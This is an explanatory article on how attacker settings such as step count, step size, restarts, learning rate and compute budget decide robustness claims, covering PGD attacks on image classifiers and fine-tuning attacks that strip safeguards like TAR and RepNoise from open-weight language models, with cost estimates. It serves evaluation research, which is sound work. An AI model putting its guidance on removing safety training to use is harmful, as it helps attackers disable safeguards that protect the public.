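# How attacker settings decide robustness claims in AI safety research

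## What a robustness claim says and which attacker settings it depends on

In machine learning, robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as its developers intend while somebody tries to make it misbehave. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) ran a standard attack on an image classifier trained with a defence called logit squeezing, and the classifier labelled 70.6% of the altered images correctly. When they ran the same attack with more and larger steps and 10,000 random starting points, accuracy fell to 5.0%.

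The two tests used the same classifier and the same limit on how far the attacker could change each pixel, and differed only in the settings of the attack.

Research on such attacks grew after Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that image classifiers mislabel pictures after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers proposed many defences, but few lasted. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that other researchers soon refute most papers that propose a defence, and they attributed much of this to the difficulty of testing. The same problem later arose in another form with language models. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set by training), anyone can train the model further to try to remove its safeguards, so researchers test those safeguards by trying to remove them the same way.

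### Three kinds of claim

A robustness claim needs a threat model that specifies who attacks, what access and resources they have, and what counts as success. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence. Without a threat model, either no experiment could contradict the claim or a trivial experiment would.

The oldest kind of claim is that a classifier resists altered inputs. The attacker takes a picture the model labels correctly and looks for a nearby picture that the model mislabels, known as an adversarial example. "Nearby" usually means that no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount, ε. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of pictures the model still labels correctly under attack. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) claimed in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that their training method raised robust accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs,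 from 1.5% to 27.9%. The attack was white-box, meaning the attacker had full access to the model.

Other claims concern unlearning, which is training a model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge or behaviour. The developer picks a forget set, whose influence on the model should be removed, and a retain set, on which the model should perform as well as before. Hazardous knowledge is commonly tested with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, where guessing scores about 25%. A score near 25% is weak evidence of forgetting, since a model can answer badly and still hold the information. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model has truly lost some piece of knowledge only if further training on data that contains none of it does not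 bring it back. A relearning attack trains an unlearned model to recover what it lost.

Claims of tamper resistance are about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) define tampering as changing a model's weights or its internal activations. They count an attack as successful if the model complies with more unsafe requests and largely keeps its general abilities. The second condition, a capability constraint, matters because a model wrecked by the attack is of little use to the attacker. The best-known claim of tamper resistance is about a method called TAR. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) state that attackers cannot remove its safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". In the conclusion of the 2024 preprint, they make the narrower claim that TAR is robust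 under the red-teaming they considered. TAR is mainly used to keep weapons-related knowledge unlearned, so testing it tests both unlearning and tamper resistance.

### What each setting does

Most of these attacks are optimisation runs. The attacker defines a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from doing what the attacker wants, and computes its gradient, the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. The attack configuration is the list of settings for one run.

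Against a classifier, the attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the picture. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

Here x is the picture after t steps, y its correct label, θ the weights and L the classifier's loss, which the attacker wants to increase. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, so every pixel moves up or down by α, the step size. If a pixel is then more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to that limit.

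Step size and number of steps together determine how far an attack can move a pixel. In the default attack that Mosbach and colleagues ran on handwritten digits, ε was 76.5 on a scale of 0 to 255, the step size was 2.55 and the number of steps was 40. A pixel therefore needs 30 steps in one direction to reach the limit ε, which leaves ten for changing direction. At the larger step size of 50, it needs only two steps to reach the limit. A schedule changes the step size during the run. The attack in *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) starts with steps of 2ε, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, and shrinks them to zero along a cosine curve. A restart is another run from a new random point within the allowed range. It helps when the loss has many separate peaks and a single run gets stuck on a low one.

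Fine-tuning applies the same arithmetic to the weights. The attacker now collects examples of the wanted behaviour and lowers the loss on them:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, \mathrm{batch}_t)$$

In fine-tuning, the step size is called the learning rate, written η. Batch size is the number of examples used to compute each gradient, and larger batches give steadier update directions but need more compute per step. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into updates; AdamW, the usual choice for language models, rescales each weight's update using running averages of past gradients. Warm-up is the part of the schedule that raises the learning rate gradually from near zero, which keeps the first updates small. The random seed determines chance events such as the order of the examples. Every fine-tuning run starts from the same published weights, so repeating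 the run with new seeds replaces the restarts used in PGD.

Two further choices have no close counterpart in attacks on pictures. One is the training data, which may be the forget set, the retain set or something unrelated. The other is whether to update all the weights (full fine-tuning) or use LoRA, which keeps each large weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a LoRA rank of 16, the attacker trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

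Written out side by side, two configurations from these sources look like this:

| Setting | Attack on a digit classifier, default version in Mosbach and colleagues | Attack on TAR, one of those rerun by Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | pixels, by at most 76.5 each | all the weights |
| Steps | 40 | 1,000 |
| Step size or learning rate | 2.55 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Schedule | constant | 30 steps of warm-up, then constant |
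| Optimiser | signed gradient | AdamW |
| Batch size | does not apply | 64 |
| Training data | does not apply | biology forget set |
| Starts or seeds | 1 start | 5 seeds |

### The worst case and the one-sided bound

Let D be a defended model, B the set of attacks that the threat model allows, and harm(D, a) the damage that attack a does, for instance the share of pictures mislabelled or the rise in WMDP score. Each a is a complete attack with its configuration filled in, so the same method at two learning rates counts as two members of B. A security claim is a claim about

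$$\max_{a \in B} \mathrm{harm}(D, a)$$

No evaluator can run all of B, which is usually infinite, so the evaluator runs a finite selection and reports the greatest harm found. That figure is a lower bound on the maximum harm, which may be far larger. Robust accuracy is one minus the share of inputs mislabelled, so the same test gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) points this out and warns about false security.

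Average loss on held-out data can be too high or too low, and more data brings it closer to the true value. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) show that a risk estimate based on attacks can only be too low, and that more test pictures do not correct this. They call the gap between the true risk and the measured risk the model's obscurity to that attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the defence PixelDefend scored 75% in its original evaluation and adversarial training (training on attacked pictures) scored 47%. Their attack, which estimates the slope of the loss from random trial changes, cut PixelDefend's score to below 10% but barely changed that of adversarial training, reversing the ranking.

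Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack refutes a robustness claim, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can work. For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting a picture as lost if any attack in the selection succeeds on it, because an attacker who wants that picture mislabelled can use whichever attack works. The number of pictures lost is then never lower than the number lost to the best single attack.

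To get a certified bound, the defender proves that no bad input exists within ε, rather than searching for one. This typically means replacing the attacker's problem with a looser one that a computer can solve exactly. The looser problem covers everything the real attacker could do and more, so its worst case is at least as bad as the true one. The true worst-case harm therefore lies between the harm found by attacks and the certified bound.

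Certificates also have limits. Mosbach and colleagues noted in 2018 that the proved accuracy was usually too low to be useful unless the model had been trained specially for certification, and that the methods did not yet scale to ImageNet. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues reported that certificates existed for small changes on ImageNet, but that the best uncertified defences often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude better. They added that a proof generally covers a specific set of images and does not extend to new ones. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) sets out theoretical limits on what such safeguards for open-weight models can achieve and calls for formal guarantees in future ones.

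### Budget and configuration

Because a test cannot cover B, the contents of B matter a great deal. The attacker budget is the compute, data, access, attempts, skill and time that the attacker is allowed. A claim may limit this budget because real attackers have limits too. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of safes, where the mark TL-15 certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating limits the burglar's tools and time, but not where the burglar drills.

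The attacker is free to choose the attack's configuration, though some settings are limited by resources. More steps, larger batches and more restarts all use more compute, and data may be hard to get. Changing the learning rate or its schedule doesn't increase the compute used in a single run. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), tripling the step size alone reduced one defence's accuracy from 48% to 26%. A robustness claim can reasonably cap total compute, and through it the number of steps and runs, but it should not fix the learning rate, since no attacker has to keep to it. Even a cap on steps needs a realistic reason, and Carlini and colleagues see few threat models in which an attacker can run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

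A robustness claim can depend on limits on the attacker's configuration that the threat model doesn't state. RepNoise, a safeguard that Rosati and colleagues published in 2024, pushes a model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise. Qi and colleagues report that its main tests used learning rates of 3, 6 and 8 × 10⁻⁵, although the stated threat model did not restrict the learning rate. They also report that the original paper acknowledged that high learning rates still break the defence. An attack that succeeds at a higher rate therefore falls within the threat model, unless it also ruins the model's general ability and the threat model rules that out.

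Because an attacker can choose any configuration within a budget, an evaluator should state that budget and search the configurations inside it. Qi and colleagues write that a threat model should name the tools in scope and that the evaluation should search the whole space of them. Hossain and colleagues search with a sweep, a series of runs under many configurations to find the strongest. Their sweep draws learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ and run lengths from 16 to 1,024 steps.

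The budget also limits which attacks count against the claim. If a defence is claimed to be robust up to a stated distance, Carlini and colleagues do not count an attack as a break when it exceeds that distance or uses a different distance measure, though such an attack may still be informative.

### Adaptive attacks and gradient masking

Searching the settings of a known attack may still not be enough to test a defence. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence being tested. Carlini and colleagues consider testing with anything less to be of very limited value, because researchers tuned existing attacks and their default settings against earlier defences. Like cryptographers, they also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, since developers cannot count on keeping a method secret.

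The most common reason for needing an adaptive attack is gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the inputs or weights that defeat it. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on some form of gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and one partially, each within its own threat model. Some of these defences passed the image through a cleaning step that has no usable gradient, which PGD needs. Because the cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, the attackers ran the cleaning step as normal but computed the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to succeed over many steps.

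Changing the learning rate or adding restarts would not have helped plain PGD where the gradient did not exist. Logit squeezing masks gradients more mildly. Mosbach and colleagues found that it leaves the gradient in place but creates many local peaks in the loss surface, where short runs from a single start tend to stop. The larger steps and extra restarts were enough to overcome this.

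## Deciding which of the attacker's resources a claim may limit

An evaluator should write the threat model before choosing any attack. Someone who runs the attacks first can easily set the limits to exclude the ones that worked. For open-weight models, most of the argument is about how much compute, data, skill and time the attacker gets.

### Limits that follow from something the attacker lacks

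Some limit is necessary because no safeguard on published weights holds against unlimited resources. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) states that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model, so a defence can at best make the attack onerous. An attacker with enough resources can instead train another model from scratch, and the cost of doing so is a natural ceiling on the budgets worth testing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters (weights), took 2.1 million hours on H100 GPUs, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Somebody who can pay for that much computing, and knows how to use it, has little reason to break the safeguards of a comparable model.

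Below that ceiling, a claim should limit only resources that real attackers are short of. Compute qualifies because GPUs cost money. Data may qualify if the examples are rare or only experts can write them. The learning rate does not qualify, because any attacker can raise it.

The TL-15 rating for safes is right to limit the attacker's tools and time but not skill. It assumes an expert, so the safe's owner doesn't have to rely on burglars being unskilled. Burglars are short of tools and time because heavy equipment is hard to carry into a building and someone may come. The owner can compare the rating's 15 minutes with the time a guard needs to arrive.

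The time limit doesn't carry over directly to open weights, because nobody will interrupt an attacker who has downloaded the model. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming an "infinitely thorough" attacker who spends as long as it takes to develop the best attack. A limit in hours therefore makes sense for open weights only if the hours cost money, as GPU time and paid labour do.

The limit on tools carries over better. Qi and colleagues accept a claim that covers only fine-tuning, as long as the developer says so, and the threat models of both RepNoise and TAR leave out other ways of changing the weights, such as pruning (deleting some of them). But pruning is not a rare tool, and a reader can learn little from even an honest claim with this restriction about an attacker who is free to prune.

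### What each unit leaves out

Developers state the attacker's budget in different units, and Casper and colleagues list the use of competing measures (tokens, steps, compute, effort) among the unsolved problems in tampering tests. According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while RepNoise's developers reported attacks with up to 10,000 examples. Readers can't tell from those two numbers which safeguard faced the larger attack.

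The work in each step depends on the batch size and the sequence length, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each example. Two of the attacks on TAR that Qi and colleagues reran each lasted 1,000 steps and differed only in batch size, 32 versus 64, so the second processed twice as many examples. If the examples can also be anywhere from 512 to 2,048 tokens long, "1,000 steps" can mean anything from 16 million to 131 million tokens.

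Counting examples accounts for batch size, but not for the length of the examples or how many times the attacker went through them. It is the right unit when the attacker lacks data, which depends on the attacker's goal. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that an attacker who wants to remove refusals doesn't have to collect harmful examples, because the safety-trained model will write them if prompted in the right way. By contrast, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who had OpenAI's resources to draw on, found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that data for advanced dangerous skills needs careful selection by specialists.

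A token count reflects batch size and length but not model size, even though each token takes nearly nine times as much compute in a 70-billion-parameter model as in an 8-billion-parameter one. A count of floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications) also reflects model size and is the best measure of compute alone, but it leaves out memory. For example, gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for any one token, so it needs fewer operations per token than an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, but the attacker's hardware must hold all 117 billion parameters.

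Money is the easiest unit for policymakers to use because it combines compute, data and labour in a single figure. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, researchers in 2023 removed the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter Meta model with one GPU and less than $200. Reports of such a figure should date it, since prices change, and state whether it includes failed runs. The figure also means little for an attacker who can already use an employer's or a university's GPUs.

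A limit on queries (requests sent to the model) makes sense while the developer keeps the weights, because the developer can count requests and close accounts. Once the weights are public, nobody counts the queries, and an attacker needs only compute to run more. Whether a limit on attempts makes sense similarly depends on whether the attacker could be noticed. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. They thought this many tries might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker privately searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter one who has to stay unnoticed on a live system. Fine-tuning a downloaded model is also private, so a claim about open weights can limit the number of runs only by limiting their total cost.

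The person-hours an attack takes depend on what the attacker starts with. Carlini and colleagues mention that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences they examined as evaluating them, so ready-made code would have saved most of the labour. The attacker may also delegate the work to an AI model. According to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), the model Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a smaller model in 4 hours and 17 minutes for $426. Inkling wrote the evaluation, prepared the data, compared training set-ups and fixed its own errors. Removing a safeguard takes much the same kind of work, although this task was harmless and the demonstration was by the model's developer.

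Skill has no natural unit, and evaluators usually describe it in words. Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers:

- ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) and other ready-made tools
- skilled developers, with one machine and public software for LoRA and other fine-tuning
- professional teams that can do full fine-tuning
- well-resourced actors, with expertise, data and compute comparable to a model developer's

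These tiers help a reader picture the attacker, but an evaluator has to specify how much compute and data the attacker has in each tier before testing anything.

### From steps to GPU-hours and dollars

The 1,000-step attack on TAR with batches of 64 is a convenient example, because the defended model has 8 billion parameters. Training all the weights takes about 6 operations per parameter per token: 2 to compute the model's output and 4 to compute the gradients. With an assumed 512 tokens per example, the attack comes to

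$$1{,}000 \times 64 \times 512 \approx 3.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{tokens}$$

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.3 \times 10^{7}) \approx 1.6 \times 10^{18}\ \text{operations}$$

The remaining steps use an assumed speed and an assumed price. The speed is about 40% of an H100's rated peak.

| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one GPU | 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second | assumed |
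| One run | about 1.1 GPU-hours | calculated |
| 40 configurations with 5 seeds each | about 220 GPU-hours | calculated |
| Rental price | $3 per GPU-hour | assumed, not a market quotation |
| Cost of one run | about $3 | calculated |
| Cost of all 200 runs | about $660 | calculated |

Storing and testing the 200 resulting models would add further costs, as would data and labour. LoRA would reduce the compute somewhat because it skips most of the gradients for the model's original weights.

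The attack would remain inexpensive even if these assumptions were well off. If the examples were four times as long, one run would cost about $13 and the whole search about $2,600. The original run takes eight minutes on eight GPUs. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that attacking a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A claim that a model withstands 1,000 steps therefore excludes almost no attackers on the basis of money.

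The two costs in the table apply to different attackers. An attacker who has to find a working configuration may need all 200 runs, while one who copies a published configuration needs only one. A budget meant to cover the first attacker has to include the failed runs.

### Budgets that developers have set before release

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers), the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. They also assumed that this attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch. But at $3 per GPU-hour, the 2.1 million hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about $6.3 million. An attacker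 at the upper end of the assumed budget could pay for that, so the assumption that they could not train such a model has to rest more on a lack of expertise than on a lack of compute.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without lowering its scores on a general science benchmark. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

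OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, an earlier model that it had rated below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. The biology version scored below o3 on three of four internal tests and one point above it on the fourth. Training on hacking challenges made little difference, and without hints, no version completed any of the simulated attacks on a computer network.

A reassuring result is more informative when the attacker is this well equipped, but it is still a lower bound on harm. Wallace and colleagues say they may have missed the model's full capability because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also describe their training only at a high level to avoid helping attackers, which makes the configuration hard for outsiders to judge. OpenAI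 showed non-public details to a few outside experts and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. Among other changes, it specified what compute, expertise and data a low-resource attacker would have, and checked with its own researchers that the fine-tuning settings were the best available.

Meta made the opposite choice for Code World Model, a programming model with 32 billion parameters. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assumes that a malicious user is not an expert in developing language models, so it leaves out malicious fine-tuning. In the hacking tests, each model got ten 15-minute attempts at each challenge. The time limit is well justified, because Meta had seen that successful attempts finished well before 15 minutes and that hardly any came later.

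The limit on skill is harder to defend because it holds only if non-experts can't get a fine-tuned copy from someone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Meta concluded that its model adds no frontier risk beyond that of existing open models, but it compared them all without malicious fine-tuning. The comparison is fair if such fine-tuning would increase each model's risk about equally. Meta did not test this, but it plans to explore fine-tuning in future evaluations.

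Casper and colleagues, writing mainly about the releases of 2025, knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines Lab did an adversarial fine-tuning study for Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model released in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists the study among the tests behind the decision to publish, alongside internal evaluations and testing by four outside organisations. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions "refusal-suppressed variants", versions altered to refuse less, but doesn't give the compute, data or time used to produce them, so a reader can't tell from the card alone how strong an attacker the conclusion covers.

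Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invites work on how safeguards degrade as a motivated attacker uses more time, data or optimisation effort, which the company treats as an open question. A single test measures harm at only one level of these resources. A full answer would be a curve of harm against resources, on which readers could find the attacker who concerns them.

### Worst-case security and the average attacker

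OpenAI tested for a highly capable attacker and Meta for an unskilled one. This difference reflects a disagreement about what a safeguard is for. Qi and colleagues distinguish worst-case security, which requires the safeguard to stop every attacker within the threat model, from average-case safety, which concerns whether an ordinary user might remove it by accident. They focus on the worst case because a model that could help cause critical harm has to withstand deliberate misuse. They concede in a footnote that some defences may be of some value because they make attacks harder on average, even if they don't improve worst-case security.

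Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. Nobody in that situation is looking for a damaging configuration, so typical settings are the right ones for testing accidental removal.

The dispute is over deliberate attackers. One argument for making attacks harder on average is that many would-be attackers are impatient or unskilled, and a safeguard that makes half of them give up prevents some harm even if the other half succeed. The size of the newest models also helps. Inkling needs at least 600 GB of GPU memory to run even when compressed, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

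However, as Tse and colleagues describe, one professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. If the 200 runs in the example above cost $660 and 1,000 people download the result, the average cost is 66 cents per person, and 999 of them pay nothing. The average attacker's cost then depends on the cheapest attack by anyone willing to share, which is a worst-case quantity. The developer also cannot recall the weights and try again.

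Sharing matters less when attackers can't use each other's work. A group that wants an unusual capability may need its own specialist data, and may prefer to keep the resulting model to itself. Hosting sites can take down copies stripped of their safeguards, although Casper and colleagues report that the sites struggle to find them. A safeguard that delays the first stripped copy by some months could also give defenders time to prepare. These points make little difference for ordinary refusal training, which is easy to remove and already missing from the thousands of shared models, so refusal training should be tested against the worst case.

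A developer can still make the narrower claim that a defense raises the average resources an attack requires, but the evidence has to support that claim. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A test with a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of detecting the failure. That test may be good enough for a population of careless users, but it provides almost no evidence about an attacker who searches for the failure. A developer who makes a claim about averages should therefore specify which attackers the average covers, what resources they would need, and why they could not download an attack that someone else has already found.

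## Attack steps, step size and restarts in tests of image classifiers

Researchers first ran into the problem of attack settings with image classifiers. The earliest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), had almost no settings to get wrong. Introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, it computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full allowed amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. That was enough against undefended classifiers. Mądry and colleagues trained one on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and FGSM reduced its accuracy from 99.2% on unaltered images to 6.4%.

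A single-step attack such as FGSM is a poor test of a defended classifier. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM images with a large ε, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but had no robustness to attacks with more steps.

### How a PGD run ends too early

PGD replaces the one large step with many small ones and begins at a random point near the original picture x:

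$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad u \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$$

PGD then repeats the update given earlier, moving every pixel by the step size α and keeping it within ε of its original value. With ε = 16 and α = 2, a pixel whose original value is 100 may take any value from 84 to 116. If it starts at 90 and every step brightens it, it reaches 116 after 13 steps, but after 10 steps it is only at 110. A pixel that starts at one end of its range needs 2ε/α steps to reach the other end, or 16 steps in this example. That is a minimum, because the gradient changes direction as the image changes and the attack needs more steps to follow it.

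Larger steps cross the range sooner, but a large α carries the picture past a nearby peak of the loss, because the steps don't shorten as the picture gets closer. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated pictures, ran 10-step PGD against a group of detectors and then tried the altered pictures on a detector left out of the group. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, with ε at about 0.031, steps of 0.01 fooled the left-out detectors 64.8% of the time, compared with 57.6% for steps of 0.03 and 40.1% for steps of 0.05. When ε was doubled, steps of 0.03 worked best of the three. The arithmetic above fits both results. Ten steps of 0.01 cover 0.1, which is more than the full range of 0.063 in the first test but less than the full range of 0.125 in the second. An evaluator who copies a step size from a test with a different ε can therefore end up with one that is too large or too small.

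The remaining risk is that the attack starts from a bad point. Mądry and colleagues measured this on an MNIST classifier that they had trained on images perturbed by PGD. With one start, its accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps and 91.8% under 100 steps. With 20 starts, it was 90.4% under 40 steps and 89.3% under 100 steps. The strongest of these attacks used fifty times as much computation as the weakest and lowered accuracy by a further 3.9 percentage points.

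They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several pictures. The runs ended at points far apart, but the final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist. The networks they tested had ordinary or adversarial training. Other researchers then relied on PGD with its default settings to test networks trained in quite different ways, and Mosbach and colleagues name several 2018 papers that did so.

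### Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

One of those papers was by Kannan and colleagues. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing penalises the classifier during training when the logits for a picture differ from the logits for an attacked copy of it:

$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert f(x_i) - f(\tilde{x}_i)\rVert^2$$

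J is the usual adversarial training loss, f(x) the list of logits, x̃ the attacked copy of x, m the batch size and λ the weight of the penalty. The penalty was meant to train the network to treat an attacked image as more similar to its original than to other images of the same class.

On ImageNet, adversarial training without the penalty scored 3.9% in their white-box tests, and the paired version scored 27.9%. They reported the worst result from eight kinds of attack with various settings, but this gave little protection because none of the attacks took more than 10 steps or moved a pixel by more than 2 per step on the scale of 0 to 255, while ε was 16. As in the pixel example above, with a uniformly random start, three pixels in eight begin too far from the end of the range that the attacker wants to reach it in 10 steps, even if every step moves toward it.

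A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the defenders' released model in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Using the defenders' own evaluation code, they raised the number of steps from the default of 20 to 100, which lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.6%.

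This was a targeted attack, like those in the original paper. The attacker picks a wrong class at random and succeeds only if the model gives exactly that label. The attack succeeded on 98.6% of the pictures. When any wrong label counted as a success, the model's accuracy was 0.1%. Neither ε nor the attacker's access to the model had changed, so the attack was within the threat model. Engstrom and colleagues tracked the loss at each step and found that attacks on the paired model took longer to converge than attacks on an undefended one, though both models ended at roughly 0% accuracy.

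In private correspondence, the defenders acknowledged the result but said that different, unreleased models had produced the figures in their paper. Strictly, then, the 0.6% result refutes the claim of robustness only for the released model, and no outsider could test the models behind the 27.9% figure. The architectures do differ, since the paper describes an Inception network and Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network. Mosbach and colleagues also noted that the released model had been trained to classify only clean pictures, with attacked copies used just for the pairing penalty, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended adding the penalty to adversarial training.

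Mosbach and colleagues filled part of this gap on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet. The accuracy of a second model that the defenders had released fell from 31.8% under 10 steps to 10.0% under 400 larger steps, and to 3.6% with 100 starts. They then trained their own models with the recommended combination of pairing and adversarial training. When half of the training pictures were attacked, accuracy under the strongest attack was 13.5% with pairing and 9.4% without it. When all of them were attacked, it was 16.5% with pairing and 16.3% without it, and pairing lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 4.2 points. So pairing may add something to adversarial training, but far less than the jump from 3.9% to 27.9% had suggested.

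Part of the weakness probably came from the choice of training attack. Kannan and colleagues trained against targeted attacks. Engstrom and colleagues objected that adversarial training is meant to prepare a network for the worst allowed picture, whatever wrong label it gets. Later evidence supports them. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, found that pre-training against untargeted attacks made a network substantially more robust, but pre-training against targeted ones did not. On Tiny ImageNet, in training where half the images were attacked, switching from targeted to untargeted attacks raised accuracy under Mosbach and colleagues' strongest attack from 9.4% to 17.9%.

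### Logit squeezing compared with adversarial training

Kannan and colleagues had also proposed clean logit pairing and logit squeezing. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen clean pictures, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Neither method uses attacked pictures in training, so both need less computation than methods that do, but this is also a reason to ask where their robustness would come from.

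The defenders had released no models of either kind, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own and tested them on 1,000 MNIST images. Their weakest attack used the settings from the defenders' MNIST test. The percentages show the models' accuracy under attack.

| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55, 1 start | 200 steps of 50, 1 start | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
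| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing alone | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Full adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Full adversarial training with pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Every row falls from left to right, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself expose a masked defence. The size of the drop relative to the extra effort is more telling. The three attacks compute up to 40, 200 and 2 million gradients per picture. Logit squeezing loses 31.6 points at the first increase and another 34.0 at the second, by which time almost nothing is left. Adversarial training loses 2.5 and then 4.7 points, and after 50,000 times as many gradients as in the first test the classifier still labels 88% of the pictures correctly. (That 88.0% is still only an upper bound.)

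The last two rows show that a stronger attack can reverse a close comparison. Adding pairing to full adversarial training appears to gain 1.4 points under the default attack but lose 2.3 points under the strongest one.

Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images along two random directions. For models trained with logit squeezing or clean logit pairing, the plots showed local peaks where attacks with few steps get stuck. An attack with a step size of 50 can jump from one peak to another, and each restart begins from a new part of the loss surface.

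They also recorded the final loss of 10,000 runs on single pictures, using the model with clean logit pairing. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct digit. If it exceeds −ln 0.1, about 2.3, the correct digit has a probability below 10%, so at least one of the other nine digits must be more probable and the attack has succeeded. For some pictures, only runs from a good starting point exceeded this threshold. If one run in a thousand does so, 20 restarts have a 2% chance of finding an adversarial example, and 10,000 restarts are almost certain to find one. In the 100,000 runs by Mądry and colleagues, one starting point was about as good as another. Their conjecture was reasonable for the networks they had studied, but it did not hold for networks trained with a penalty on the logits.

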